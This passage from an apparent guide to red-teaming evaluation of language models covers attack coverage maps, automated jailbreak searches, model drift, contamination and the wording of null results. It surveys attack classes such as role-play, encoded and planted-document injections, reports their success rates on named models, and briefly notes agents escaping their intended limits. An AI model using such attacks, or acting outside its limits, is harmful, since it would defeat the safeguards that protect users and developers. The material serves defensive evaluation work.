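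A stronger test would be for developers to repair the suspected weakness and change nothing else. If the attack classes all depend on that weakness, success rates should fall in every class, including those the developers didn't use for the repair. A fall only in the classes they used would suggest that the model had learned to recognise those attacks. The researchers would also need to check that the model had not started refusing more requests in general, since that would lower every success rate without repairing the weakness.

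Kaur asks evaluators to report attack success on held-out families alongside their main results. To do this, the team could finish its tests, write down its prediction, and then ask another group to choose a fifth class. That class should differ from the first four in more than wording, such as instructions planted in a document. If the new attacks failed, that would be better evidence of general resistance than the failure of another 130 role-play prompts. One reproducible success would show that the first four classes had not represented the fifth.

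## How to map what was tested and what was not

To pick a useful fifth attack class, another group has to know what the first four left out. A coverage map shows this in a table of possible kinds of attack, where the team marks the ones it has tried. Coverage is the share of the table that is marked. The team can count the kinds it tried from its log, but someone has to choose which kinds the table lists, and that choice largely determines the result. The team's coverage is 100 per cent if the table lists only role-play, encoded text, translation and style instructions, but about a third of 1 per cent on the map below.

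Sending more prompts does not necessarily increase coverage. An Anthropic exercise in the review by Feffer and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks, but some of its testers kept to one easy risk area. Diversity, or how much the prompts differ from one another, does not guarantee coverage either. Each of the team's 130 role-plays could use a different character, and they could all still be one kind of attack. If the team instead put the same sentence in a chat message, a document and an audio file, it would cover three kinds of attack with almost no diversity.

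The automated search by Wei and colleagues has separate limits for all of these: a maximum number of prompts, a minimum diversity and a minimum coverage. In their experiments, the diversity limit kept the search from producing endless variants of a few templates, and the coverage limit kept it from neglecting whole categories. They define coverage as

(categories in which at least one attack succeeded) / (all categories chosen).

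The search found 47 weaknesses in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, across all six categories, so its coverage was 100 per cent. Human experts with the same query budget found 12 weaknesses. But by this formula, a model that resisted every attack would have a coverage of zero, the same as a model nobody had tested. To know what was tested, an evaluator should count the categories tried and record the successes separately.

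### A map for the 520 prompts

The map below describes an attack by five properties: where it enters the system, what the attacker can see, what the attacker wants, what language or medium the attack uses, and how many turns the conversation has.

| Dimension | Possible values | Values the 520 prompts touch |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | User message, retrieved document, tool output, memory, fine-tuning, supply chain | User message |
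| Attacker access | Responses only, also details of the defences, also the model's weights | Responses only |
| Goal | Disrupt the system, corrupt its output, extract private information, get forbidden help | Get forbidden help |
| Language or modality | English text, text in other languages, images, audio | English text, text in other languages |
| Turns | One, several | One |

Fine-tuning is further training on new examples, which an attacker may be able to supply. The supply chain includes models, data and software the developer obtained from others. Memory has its own entry because an attack there can outlast the conversation. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a security vendor's summary of a list discussed below, notes that an injection in memory affects every later session that reads it. The summary also describes instructions hidden in images, audio or video as a growing threat with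 few defences.

Each combination of five values is a cell, which gives 6 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 576 cells. The team's four classes fall into two of them. Role-play, encoded text and style instructions are all in the cell for single English messages requesting forbidden help, and translation is in the cell that differs only in language. The coverage is therefore 2/576, or 0.35 per cent.

The team wrote too few prompts to put even one in every cell. Testing every cell with 130 prompts would take 74,880 prompts, and spending seven expert hours on each cell would take about two working years. Each new dimension multiplies the total. Trying each of the 15 jailbreak patterns listed by Hawkins and colleagues in every cell would make 8,640 combinations.

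Some of these cells do not apply to every system. The recipe chatbot may take only text and have no documents, tools or memory. If its owner also leaves fine-tuning and the supply chain to the model's provider, and the weights are secret, 32 cells remain and the team has covered 6 per cent of them. The owner can exclude memory because the chatbot has none, but the supply chain does exist and is excluded only because the owner trusts the provider with it. A useful map therefore distinguishes "not applicable" from "not tested" and gives a reason for each exclusion.

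### Testing pairs instead of every combination

Software engineers have long had to test programs with too many combinations of settings to try each one. One solution is pairwise testing, in which every pair of values from two different dimensions occurs together in at least one test. The map contains 140 such pairs, for example "retrieved document" with "images". Each cell contains ten of them, and a well-chosen set of 24 cells covers all 140. No smaller set can, because each of the six entry points has to occur with each of the four goals.

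Covering every pair of values instead of every cell reduces the number of tests more as the map grows. Ten dimensions with four values each produce over a million cells, but fewer than 30 tests can cover every pair. The team's two cells contain 14 of the 140 pairs in its own map, so its pair coverage is 10 per cent.

If the team had spread its 520 prompts evenly over the 24 cells, it could have sent at least 21 to each, but it would have learned less about each cell. If all 21 failed, the success rate in that cell could still be as high as about 13 per cent by the exact formula behind the rule of three, compared with 2.3 per cent for a class with 130 prompts. The cells also take different amounts of time to test, because a fine-tuning attack may require the team to train a model, while a chat message takes seconds.

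The case for testing pairs comes from studies of ordinary software faults. In 2004, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined failure reports from several kinds of software. They found that in a NASA database system, a single value triggered 67 per cent of failures, and no more than two values together triggered 93 per cent. But those faults were accidents, and an attacker can search for rare combinations on purpose. Suppose a system fails only when an image in a retrieved document contains an instruction that takes effect several turns later. A pairwise test would cover every pair of these three conditions but might never combine all three. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 96 cells.

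### Published lists as denominators

Evaluators can also use a published list of attacks as their denominator. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of NIST's taxonomy, classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its index for generative AI has 20 entries but only 13 kinds of attack, because some appear under more than one heading. Prompt injection by the user appears four times because it can serve four goals. All 520 of the evaluation team's prompts belong in one entry, prompt injection for misuse.

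The taxonomy excludes failures that happen without an attacker, such as plain inaccuracy, and is not meant to be exhaustive. NIST published its last two editions in January 2024 and March 2025. A June 2025 note on the web page for the edition by Vassilev and colleagues reports an error on the page where the index begins that a later revision will fix, so even the count of 20 may change. New papers appear much faster than new editions. In a presentation on the taxonomy, Vassilev reported that a search had found more than 11,354 papers on such attacks published between 2021 and July 2024.

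ATLAS, a public database run by the US non-profit MITRE, divides attacks by tactics (the attacker's aims at each stage) and techniques (the methods for achieving them). It therefore includes steps that a test of refusals doesn't cover, such as gathering information about the target beforehand. Jailbreaking is a single technique in ATLAS, so the team's four classes cover one entry, or two if its encoded prompts also count as obfuscation. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) explains that each technique has a maturity level. The lowest, "feasible", means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, so the scale excludes ideas that nobody has made work.

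ATLAS also changes often, so a coverage figure based on it means little without the version number. It had 66 techniques in September 2025 and, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, 84 in November. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS has since moved to monthly releases.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes two lists of ten risks. OWASP (2026) covers applications built on language models, while OWASP (2025) covers agents. Each list includes only the ten risks ranked most important, so it leaves out other real risks. The entries also overlap. Suppose an assistant that only needs to summarise emails can also send them, and an attacker's email makes it forward a confidential message. That one attack involves the top three risks on the language-model list: prompt injection, disclosure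 of sensitive information and excessive agency (the system can do more than its job requires). A team that ran only this test could truthfully say that its testing involved three of the ten entries.

| List | What it divides by | Entries | Entries the 520 prompts touch | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy, generative AI | Attacker's goal and kind of attack | 20 | 1 | Editions in 2024 and 2025 |
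| MITRE ATLAS | Attacker's aims and techniques | 84 in November 2025, more since | 1 or 2 | Monthly |
| OWASP, language models | Ranked risks to applications | 10 | 1 | Third edition in August 2026 |
| OWASP, agents | Ranked risks from agents | 10 | 0 | First edition in December 2025 |

OWASP's ranking of risks for language models also shows a problem with using past incidents to choose the denominator for test coverage. ReversingLabs, a security company, reports that OWASP's project collected 7,714 incidents, found 6,639 detailed enough to classify, and gave the incident data a quarter of the weight in the 2026 ranking. An expert vote made up the rest, because one unusual year of incidents could otherwise override the experts' judgement. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security testing company Citadelo, prompt injection ranked first overall but would have fallen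 outside the top ten if only incidents had counted. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which companies work hard to prevent prompt injection, so fewer attacks become recorded incidents. An evaluator who tested only what the incident record contains would skip an attack because others had been guarding against it.

The last risk on the agent list is "rogue agents", which felipepenha summarises in *OWASP Top 10 Agentic* as a loss of control or unsafe behaviour that takes an agent outside its intended limits. This can happen without an attacker, and NIST's taxonomy leaves such failures out. To cover this risk, an evaluator has to observe the agent during ordinary work as well as under attack.

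### Searches that fill a grid

Once a team has a map, it can automate the search for attacks in the empty cells. In 2024 Samvelyan and colleagues introduced Rainbow Teaming, which uses a grid of ten kinds of harm by ten styles of attack. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found for it so far. A language model rewrites a prompt from one cell to fit another, then sends it to the target model. If a judge finds the response more harmful than the one produced by that cell's current prompt, the new prompt replaces the current one. The method reached attack success rates above 90 per cent on all the models in the study.

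An ordinary automated attack tends to repeat whatever worked first. In a grid, a prompt competes only with others in its cell, so a very effective role-play for one harm cannot displace a weaker attack for another harm. A good prompt can also be adapted for neighbouring cells.

RainbowPlus, a 2025 successor to Rainbow Teaming, keeps several prompts in each cell of the grid. For one small model it collected 10,418 distinct prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. The extra prompts help a developer who wants training examples, but they don't extend coverage beyond the grid. Neither method will find that a model obeys instructions in a calendar entry if the grid contains only harms and styles of chat message.

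If the search finds no successful attack for a cell, the model may resist that combination, or the program that rewrites the prompts may be bad at producing it. The team can often tell which by running the same search on a positive control.

### Estimating kinds that have not appeared

A map covers only the kinds of attack that someone thought to put on it, but the pattern of successes can indicate how many other kinds the same search would still find. Suppose a larger campaign against another model produces 60 successful attacks, and analysts sort them into 18 kinds. Six kinds occurred once, four occurred twice, and the other eight account for the remaining 46 successes. I. J. Good published a way to use such counts in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's from their wartime codebreaking. The Good-Turing estimate is

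probability that the next success is of a new kind ≈ *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*,

where *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of kinds seen exactly once and *n* is the number of successes. Here it is 6/60, so about 10 per cent of further successes should be of new kinds.

This is because a success picked at random from the 60 has a 6 in 60 chance of being one of the six whose kind occurred only once, and only those six differ in kind from all the others. If the sixty-first success comes from the same process, its chance of being of a new kind should be about the same.

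The estimate is rough for a sample this small. By a standard formula, its standard error is

√[*f*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*) + 2*f*<sub>2</sub>] / *n*,

where *f*<sub>2</sub> is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. In the example this comes to 6 percentage points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from zero to about 22 per cent. The same counts give a rough minimum for the number of kinds still missing. An estimator by the statistician Anne Chao, *f*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>/(2*f*<sub>2</sub>), puts it at four or five.

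Ecologists use statistical methods to estimate how many species they have missed in a forest. In 2018 Marcel Böhme applied these methods to fuzzing, in which a program feeds large numbers of generated inputs to software to make it fail. He treated each input as an observed animal and each behaviour of the software as a species. Plotting the number of behaviours found against the number of inputs tried gives a discovery curve, which rises steeply at first and flattens as new behaviours become rare. The Good-Turing estimate gives the curve's current slope.

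The approach also works for a campaign that has found no errors, if the tester counts every kind of behaviour and treats any error as a new kind. The chance of a new kind of behaviour is then at least as large as the chance of a first error. The team with 520 failed attacks could sort its responses this way, but it would probably gain little. If 13 kinds of refusal occurred once each, the estimated chance of a new kind of response would be 2.5 per cent, well above the 0.57 per cent limit the team already has from the rule of three.

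In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues use the same count to study what language models know. They argue that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in a model's training data appear only once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong before any further training. The count is harder to apply to attacks, for several reasons.

The estimate depends on how finely the analysts divide the successes. It is 100 per cent if they treat every different wording as its own kind, because all 60 successes are then unique, and zero if they group them all as jailbreaks. They should therefore fix the sorting rule before they see the results, and a second person should be able to apply it and get similar counts.

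The estimate also assumes that the campaign draws its attacks independently from one unchanging source, which is not true when attackers adapt. In 2021 Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz studied fuzzers that learn from earlier inputs and found that the usual estimators substantially understated the remaining risk. The estimators assumed a constant chance of finding a given error, but that chance rose as the fuzzer learned. A tester who stopped when the estimate reached the intended level of risk might have needed to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer to actually reach it. Human attackers learn too, and in a public competition they may copy each other, which makes some kinds of attack look more common than they are.

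A flat discovery curve may also mean only that the method cannot find the weaknesses that remain. Wei and colleagues report that their search kept finding new weaknesses after the other methods they tried had levelled off. A team using only one of those other methods could have wrongly concluded that the model had few weaknesses left. The 10 per cent in the example also excludes kinds of attack that the campaign could not have produced, such as injections in documents if it sent only chat messages.

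### What a full map can hide

A team could cover all 576 cells with one weak attack in each, and the map would look the same as if the attacks had been strong. AgentDojo's fixed template, for example, would fill the same cell as the far more successful adaptive search. The team should therefore record in each cell the number of independent attempts, the effort behind them, whether the attacks were adaptive, and how well they worked on a positive control. If they failed on the control too, the team should treat the cell as untested.

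Counting techniques is no substitute for this information. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity and compared their methods with ATT&CK, MITRE's older database of cyberattack techniques. The least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. These people were using AI to attack other systems, not attacking the AI itself, but the result is a reason not to judge testers by how many listed techniques they try.

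A cell can also look tested when the judge could not have recognised a successful attack there. Feffer and colleagues point out that when language models do the red-teaming, the programs that score replies for offensiveness are trained on existing collections, which contain only certain types of offence. If a model produces another type, the judge may record the successful attack as a failure.

Anthropic also concluded that ATT&CK did not fully capture what made the AI-enabled attackers dangerous, even though security teams had used and extended the database for years. Lists of attacks on AI systems are younger and change faster. A team that had tried all 66 techniques in ATLAS in September 2025 would have covered 79 per cent of the list two months later, when it had grown to 84.

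## Why findings lose validity as models and attackers change

Attack lists go out of date, and so do test results. The team that used the 520 prompts reported that no attack worked. If one role-play had reliably succeeded, the team would have reported that this attack works. Either finding would remain true of the week of the test, but the two would stop being true of the system people use today for different reasons.

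A finding that an attack works stops being true when the provider blocks the attack, which may happen before the finding is published. Anyone can check by sending the prompt again. Later discoveries by attackers can't make the finding false, and it may remain true of copies the provider doesn't control. If a company downloaded the model's weights before the fix, its copy is still vulnerable.

A finding that no attack worked stops being valid when a change to the system introduces a vulnerability, or when attackers learn something new, even if the system stays the same. Sending the same 520 prompts again can reveal some changes to the system, but not what attackers have learned since.

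### What can change after a test

A provider can change each part of a target system separately. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes such as fine-tuning, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) and quantization (storing the weights less precisely to make the model cheaper to run). Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks, as *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) points out. Providers can retrain a separate filter much more often, so it may change several times while the model's weights stay the same.

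A system prompt takes seconds to edit. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) reports three incidents in 2025 in which X users received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

New tools create new entry points for attackers. If the recipe chatbot's owner later lets it read web pages, the team's result doesn't cover prompt injections in those pages.

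Some products also have a router, a program that decides which model answers each message. A change in the router can send the same prompt to a different model, even if the models themselves have not changed. OpenAI uses a router to send particularly sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot run large-scale automated tests of this routing.

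Eventually the provider retires the model version that was tested. Unless its weights are public, outsiders can no longer reproduce the result, which then describes a system nobody can use.

### What a version name fixes

Developers specify a model by name when their programs send requests to it through an API. Some names contain a date, such as "gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09", and are meant to refer to one fixed version. Others are aliases, such as "gpt-5-chat-latest", which the provider can later point to a newer version. A report that gives only an alias doesn't identify which version the team tested.

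*LLM Spirals of Delusion* shows how much a model's behaviour can change under the same API name. The researchers had a language model play users who drift into delusional beliefs, and scored the chatbot's responses. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as many harmful behaviours as helpful ones. In October, the ratio was roughly the reverse. The August conversations came from an earlier benchmark, so differences in set-up could explain part of the change, but GPT-4o's scores were about the same in both months, which makes that less likely. The study did not test jailbreaks.

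A model can behave differently in a chat product than through the API. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat window. A team that tests through the API because it is easier to automate may be testing a system its customers never use.

A dated model name is better than an alias, but at most it fixes the weights. The provider can still change the filters that check messages before and after the model sees them, as Anthropic did when it added a filter to Claude Fable 5. Customers also have to trust that the weights haven't changed, since they have no practical way to check, as Chauvin and colleagues observe.

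### Detecting a change from outside

Statisticians have tried to supply one. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the question as a comparison of two samples. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a reference, which can be the original weights or the same API at an earlier date. The test then measures how similar the answers are, by counting the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token:

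distance = *W*<sub>1</sub> + *W*<sub>2</sub> − 2*B*,

where *W*<sub>1</sub> and *W*<sub>2</sub> are the average similarity of answers within each sample and *B* is the average similarity between the samples. If both come from the same model, answers should be as similar between samples as within them, and the distance should be close to zero. To find out how large a distance chance alone can produce, the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two samples and recalculates it.

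With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent, meaning that it caught a typical case of quantization or watermarking about three times in four. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model) that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each check cost less than a dollar, and eleven endpoints gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released.

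Chauvin and colleagues made such checks cheap enough to run every hour. Their method sends the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, along with the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly, but a lasting shift in their averages indicates a change. Checking one endpoint hourly would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

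Researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on models with public weights. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes occurred at random at that rate, an endpoint would have a 42 per cent chance of going a year without one. But the rate varied from 2.2 a year at one provider to zero at three others. No provider confirmed a specific change. Two replied that they could not share details, and one added that it made changes regularly.

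The method works only where the provider returns the probabilities. On a large marketplace, 23 per cent of the endpoints the researchers could reach did so. The method doesn't show what changed or whether the system became safer. It can also miss the changes that matter most to a security evaluator. For example, a new filter that blocks only harmful requests would not change the response to "x".

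A finding of "no change" is also a null result and has the same weaknesses as the team's. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, used the test by Gao and colleagues and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" differed from the official model. It warns that passing the test would not have proved the reseller honest, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asks anyone who reports no drift to state how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan also recommends first comparing two samples from the same unchanged model to see how much they differ by chance.

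A careful test can miss drift in one setting that is obvious in another. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a retest that finds no drift with reasoning on may not apply to their version of the system.

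### Old attacks on newer versions

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early study of drift, contains one of the clearest examples of an attack becoming less effective as models change. The researchers sent 100 sensitive questions to the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, as plain text and again inside a popular role-play jailbreak, then labelled the responses by hand.

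| Share of questions answered | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, with jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, with jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

The jailbreak's success rate on GPT-4 fell by more than half in three months, but on GPT-3.5 it barely fell. GPT-3.5 answered only six more of the plain questions in June than it had three months earlier. Scores on common benchmarks tended to change less. *ChatLog* (2023), which put the same questions to ChatGPT every day or every month, found mostly changes of less than 5 per cent on them.

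Over longer periods, old attacks tend to become less effective. *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell with each newer model, most clearly within a model family. *SoK* (2026) reports a similar gap between older and newer models released from 2023 to 2025. Attacks on the two most robust models it tested still succeeded about 17 per cent of the time on average, and advanced attacks that use several messages or combine techniques succeeded more than half the time.

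But a general trend doesn't guarantee that any particular update is an improvement. *PandaGuard* (2025) found that safety did not consistently improve over time, and that some Qwen3 models were easier to jailbreak than the older Qwen2.5. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) examined requests such as translating a harmful text provided by the user. One later version each of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored worse than the version before it. The researchers suspect a trade-off between capability and safety, since the less capable versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo also carried less risk.

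More recently, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, sending each one 7,826 harmful requests with two automated attacks. One attack reworded each request once to make it more persuasive, and the other searched adaptively through many versions. The models appear in order of release.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
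|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, one attempt | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Adaptive search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Both combined | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

The combined rate was three times as high for Fable 5.1 as for Fable 5, so the earlier result would have understated the updated model's vulnerability. But under adaptive search, the success rate for requests that endanger children fell from 10.2 to 5.5 per cent after the update.

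Franco used a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, so part of the increase in harmful responses may come from a better attacker. A better attacker would not explain the fall in the child-safety category, but Franco claims only that the overall rate rose, not by how much. Fable 5 also returned nothing to 44 per cent of the attempts, compared with 24 per cent for Fable 5.1, and an empty response cannot be harmful. Among the attempts that got a response, the gap under adaptive search shrinks to 9.7 per cent for Fable 5 against 12.1 per cent for Fable 5.1. For persuasion it remains wide, at 0.7 against 9.5 per cent. Franco also tested the models without the filters and monitoring that a finished product might have.

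A broad finding can remain true after a model update that changes a more detailed one. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI's null result for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also holds for their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Yet Franco's combined success rate halved between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

The risk from many small updates adds up. Suppose each update has a 10 per cent chance of reversing a result, independently of the others. The result then survives *k* updates with probability 0.9<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 48 per cent after seven. At 2 per cent per update, it would be 87 per cent. Both rates are invented, and the real chance depends on the update, since a change in the chatbot's tone is less likely to reverse a result than a fix aimed at the tested attack. Seven updates would take about eight years at the average rate that Chauvin and colleagues measured, but a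 recipe site that edits its system prompt every fortnight would make seven updates in 14 weeks.

### New attacks on an unchanged system

Piet and colleagues tested how much attackers alone can change a result by keeping a jailbreak detector fixed. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages from February to December 2023, trained the detector on the first month's data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent. In a test of 500 jailbreaks, the detector would have missed about one at the start and about 27 at the end.

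The jailbreaks came from public collections, and the researchers assumed that the people who wrote them did not know about the detector and so were not trying to evade it. The researchers also simulated part of the timeline by drawing jailbreaks from archived copies of a website in proportion to users' votes. The figures therefore describe ordinary change in what people shared in 2023, and a determined attacker could presumably have made the detector fail sooner.

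Each week, the detector labelled the new messages itself and was retrained on those labels. This cut its miss rate over the whole period from 4 to 0.3 per cent when it was set to flag one harmless message in 1,000. The method works while new jailbreaks resemble old ones, but the detector may label an entirely new kind as harmless and then be retrained on that wrong label.

For such cases, Piet and colleagues built a second method that separates the suspected jailbreak from the request and tries it with other requests known to be harmful. If the model starts answering those, the text is probably a jailbreak. This method missed more attacks than the detector overall, but it caught some unfamiliar ones that the detector did not.

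### When test prompts become training data

Developers can also make a test obsolete by training on it, sometimes by accident when they collect its prompts in web data. Suppose a model answers 20 per cent of requests like the 520 in AdvBench, and further training teaches it to refuse only those 520. The measured attack success rate falls to zero, but an attacker who writes new requests still succeeds 20 per cent of the time.

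Researchers call this contamination, and it is hard to prevent. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how quickly people copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets. Even a benchmark with restricted access can leak, for example when a developer trains one model on the output of another that has been exposed to it.

A controlled experiment outside security measured how much training on a test can raise a model's score. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared two copies of a small model that had trained on similar amounts of material. One copy's material included three repetitions of six maths and science tests. That copy averaged 53.3 per cent on those tests, while the other averaged 42.5 per cent.

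The evidence for security tests is less direct. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the accuracy of one filter, Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0 per cent on public prompts to 33.8 per cent on new ones. Contamination could explain the drop, but the new prompts were also subtler, so they may have been harder. A better comparison would use two sets of prompts that the same people wrote in the same way, with only one set published. *SoK* also reports two experiments on whether newer models did well because their developers had trained on HarmBench, and still concludes that the newer models were more robust.

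### Repeating the test

The obvious remedy is to test again, and CSET recommends regular exercises for anyone who wants to track changes over time. But a retest that gives a different result doesn't by itself show why. The system may have changed, the attackers may have improved, or both. To separate these effects, a team needs four results:

| | Original system | Current system |
|---|---|---|
| Original attacks | The first result | Shows the effect of changes to the system |
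| New attacks | Shows what attackers have learned | Shows how secure the system is now |

Franco's comparison of the two Fable models lacks a result for the new attacker against the original system, Fable 5. Franco acknowledges that this test would determine how much of the increase came from the attacker. A team can run it only while Fable 5 is available.

The team also has to keep the counting rule and the number of tries the same. Nguyen and colleagues found that a different scoring procedure could move the same kind of attack from the top of a ranking to the bottom. Even an unchanged procedure can mislead if the model's style changes. Chen and colleagues found that the share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran and passed their tests fell from 52 to 10 per cent between March and June. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, and with the marks removed,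 70 per cent of its answers passed. The code had improved even though the score fell. Similarly, a judge that searches for the wording of old refusals could miss refusals that a newer model words differently.

Software developers keep regression suites, which are old tests they rerun after every change to check that faults they fixed have not returned. An evaluator can do the same with attacks that once worked. CSET suggests also recording how many characters or words a tester has to change before an old attack works on the new version of the model. If changing three words is enough, the developer has probably blocked the original wording and left the weakness in place.

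A regression suite can't reveal new weaknesses, and it becomes less informative as developers train on the attacks in it. Evaluators therefore also have to write new attacks, which makes results harder to compare. A team can keep part of the old set, leave some of the new prompts unpublished, and report scores on the old and new prompts separately. Benchmarks have the same problem. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* uses attacks selected with a taxonomy that its developers built after version 0.5. If a model's score differs between the two versions, the difference may be due more to changes in the test than to changes in the model.

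Repetition also costs money. Chauvin and colleagues report that one volunteer project, which tested five models four times a day on general benchmarks, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Franco dropped a third attack on Fable 5.1 because it was too expensive. To save money, Chauvin and colleagues propose using their method as a cheap monitor that triggers the expensive test. But frequent checks produce false alarms. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, checking an unchanged system weekly would produce two or three false alarms a year, and checking it hourly would produce more than 400. Chauvin and colleagues therefore flagged a change only when their measure was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, at the risk of missing smaller changes.

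Small retests can also miss a substantial drop in security. Suppose the team sends its 520 prompts to the updated model and three succeed, where none did before. Each is a weakness the developer should fix, but the difference could easily be due to chance, so the team can't conclude that the update made the model less secure. It would need six successes for a statistically significant difference. The true success rate would have to rise to about 1.5 per cent for the team to have an 80 per cent chance of seeing that many.

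Under any retesting schedule, new weaknesses can go undetected between tests. If a team retests every three months with prompts that can detect a lasting weakness, it will find that weakness about six weeks after it appears, on average. The team will probably miss a faulty system prompt that was live for only a weekend.

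## How to word a finding so that it claims no more than was shown

The team's conclusion that "the model is secure" needs at least a date, which it lacks, because the result can stop being true between two tests. The team can fix this by adding a scope statement, a short passage describing what the evaluators tested, what happened, and the limits of their claim.

### The parts of a scope statement

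The table gives a scope statement for the team's week. The dates and the judge's error rate are hypothetical.

| Part | Entry for the team's test |
|---|---|
| System and date | The model's version of 10 February 2026, with an annex for its system prompt, settings and filters. Test dates: 2 to 8 March 2026 |
| Threat model | A user who can only send chat messages and read the responses, and who wants help that the developer forbids |
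| Attack classes and effort | Role-play, encoded text, translation and style instructions. One week's work, with no changes to the prompts after a refusal |
| Trial unit | One prompt, sent once |
| Counts | No successes in 520 trials, 130 per class |
| Judge and its error | A language model with written instructions, which recognised 80 of 100 known successes |
| Limit | A success rate of at most 0.72 per cent for further prompts from the same four classes, with 95 per cent confidence |
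| Not tested | Planted documents, tools, memory, images, audio, conversations of several messages, attackers who revise their attacks |
| What ends the claim | A change to the model, system prompt, filters or tools; a new attack that works on this version; or 8 June 2026, whichever comes first |

The limit is higher than the 0.57 per cent from the rule of three because the judge misses a fifth of real successes. A count of zero limits only the successes that the judge would have recognised, so the team divides 0.57 by 0.8. With the HarmBench classifier, which missed 16 of 26 successes in one test by Wan and colleagues, the limit would be 1.5 per cent. The team has to measure the share of successes its judge misses on harmful responses from a positive control.

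The last row has an expiry date as well as a list of events, because readers won't hear about every change to a filter.

A report of a successful attack needs to state its scope too. If the 521st prompt works, the team could write that the prompt got a forbidden answer from the February version in 7 of 20 tries on 9 March, and that nobody has yet tried it with other requests. If the team wrote only "We jailbroke the model", readers would have to guess whether the jailbreak is universal or narrow.

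### Kaur's template

Kaur proposes a longer form with 22 entries for a laboratory to complete for each model and type of harm before it relies on a null result. Many of the entries match the table above. Others come from Kaur's statistics, such as the attack's success rate on a positive control, its highest plausible success rate on a safe model, and the likelihood ratio calculated from the two. Kaur also asks for the smallest difference the test was designed to detect, which the team must fix in advance so that it cannot choose a flattering one afterwards.

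In the final entry, the laboratory has to say whether the harm may be too rare for any affordable test to rule out and, if so, what other evidence it relies on.

Few developers publish even the exact numbers of harmful outcomes and trials behind a result. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that came with both numbers. None of the documents showed how far the outcomes depended on one another.

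The template has no entry for the judge, although Kaur stresses elsewhere that the scoring rule determines the harm rate. It also has no entry for the date or for events that would end the claim. In addition, it uses *m* for the number of responses per prompt, but in the formula for the effective sample size *m* has to mean the number of prompts in a group. A team that sent each prompt once and followed the template literally would enter 1 and get an effective sample size of 520, however similar its prompts were. With the correct value of 130 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 37.

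### How strong a claim 520 prompts support

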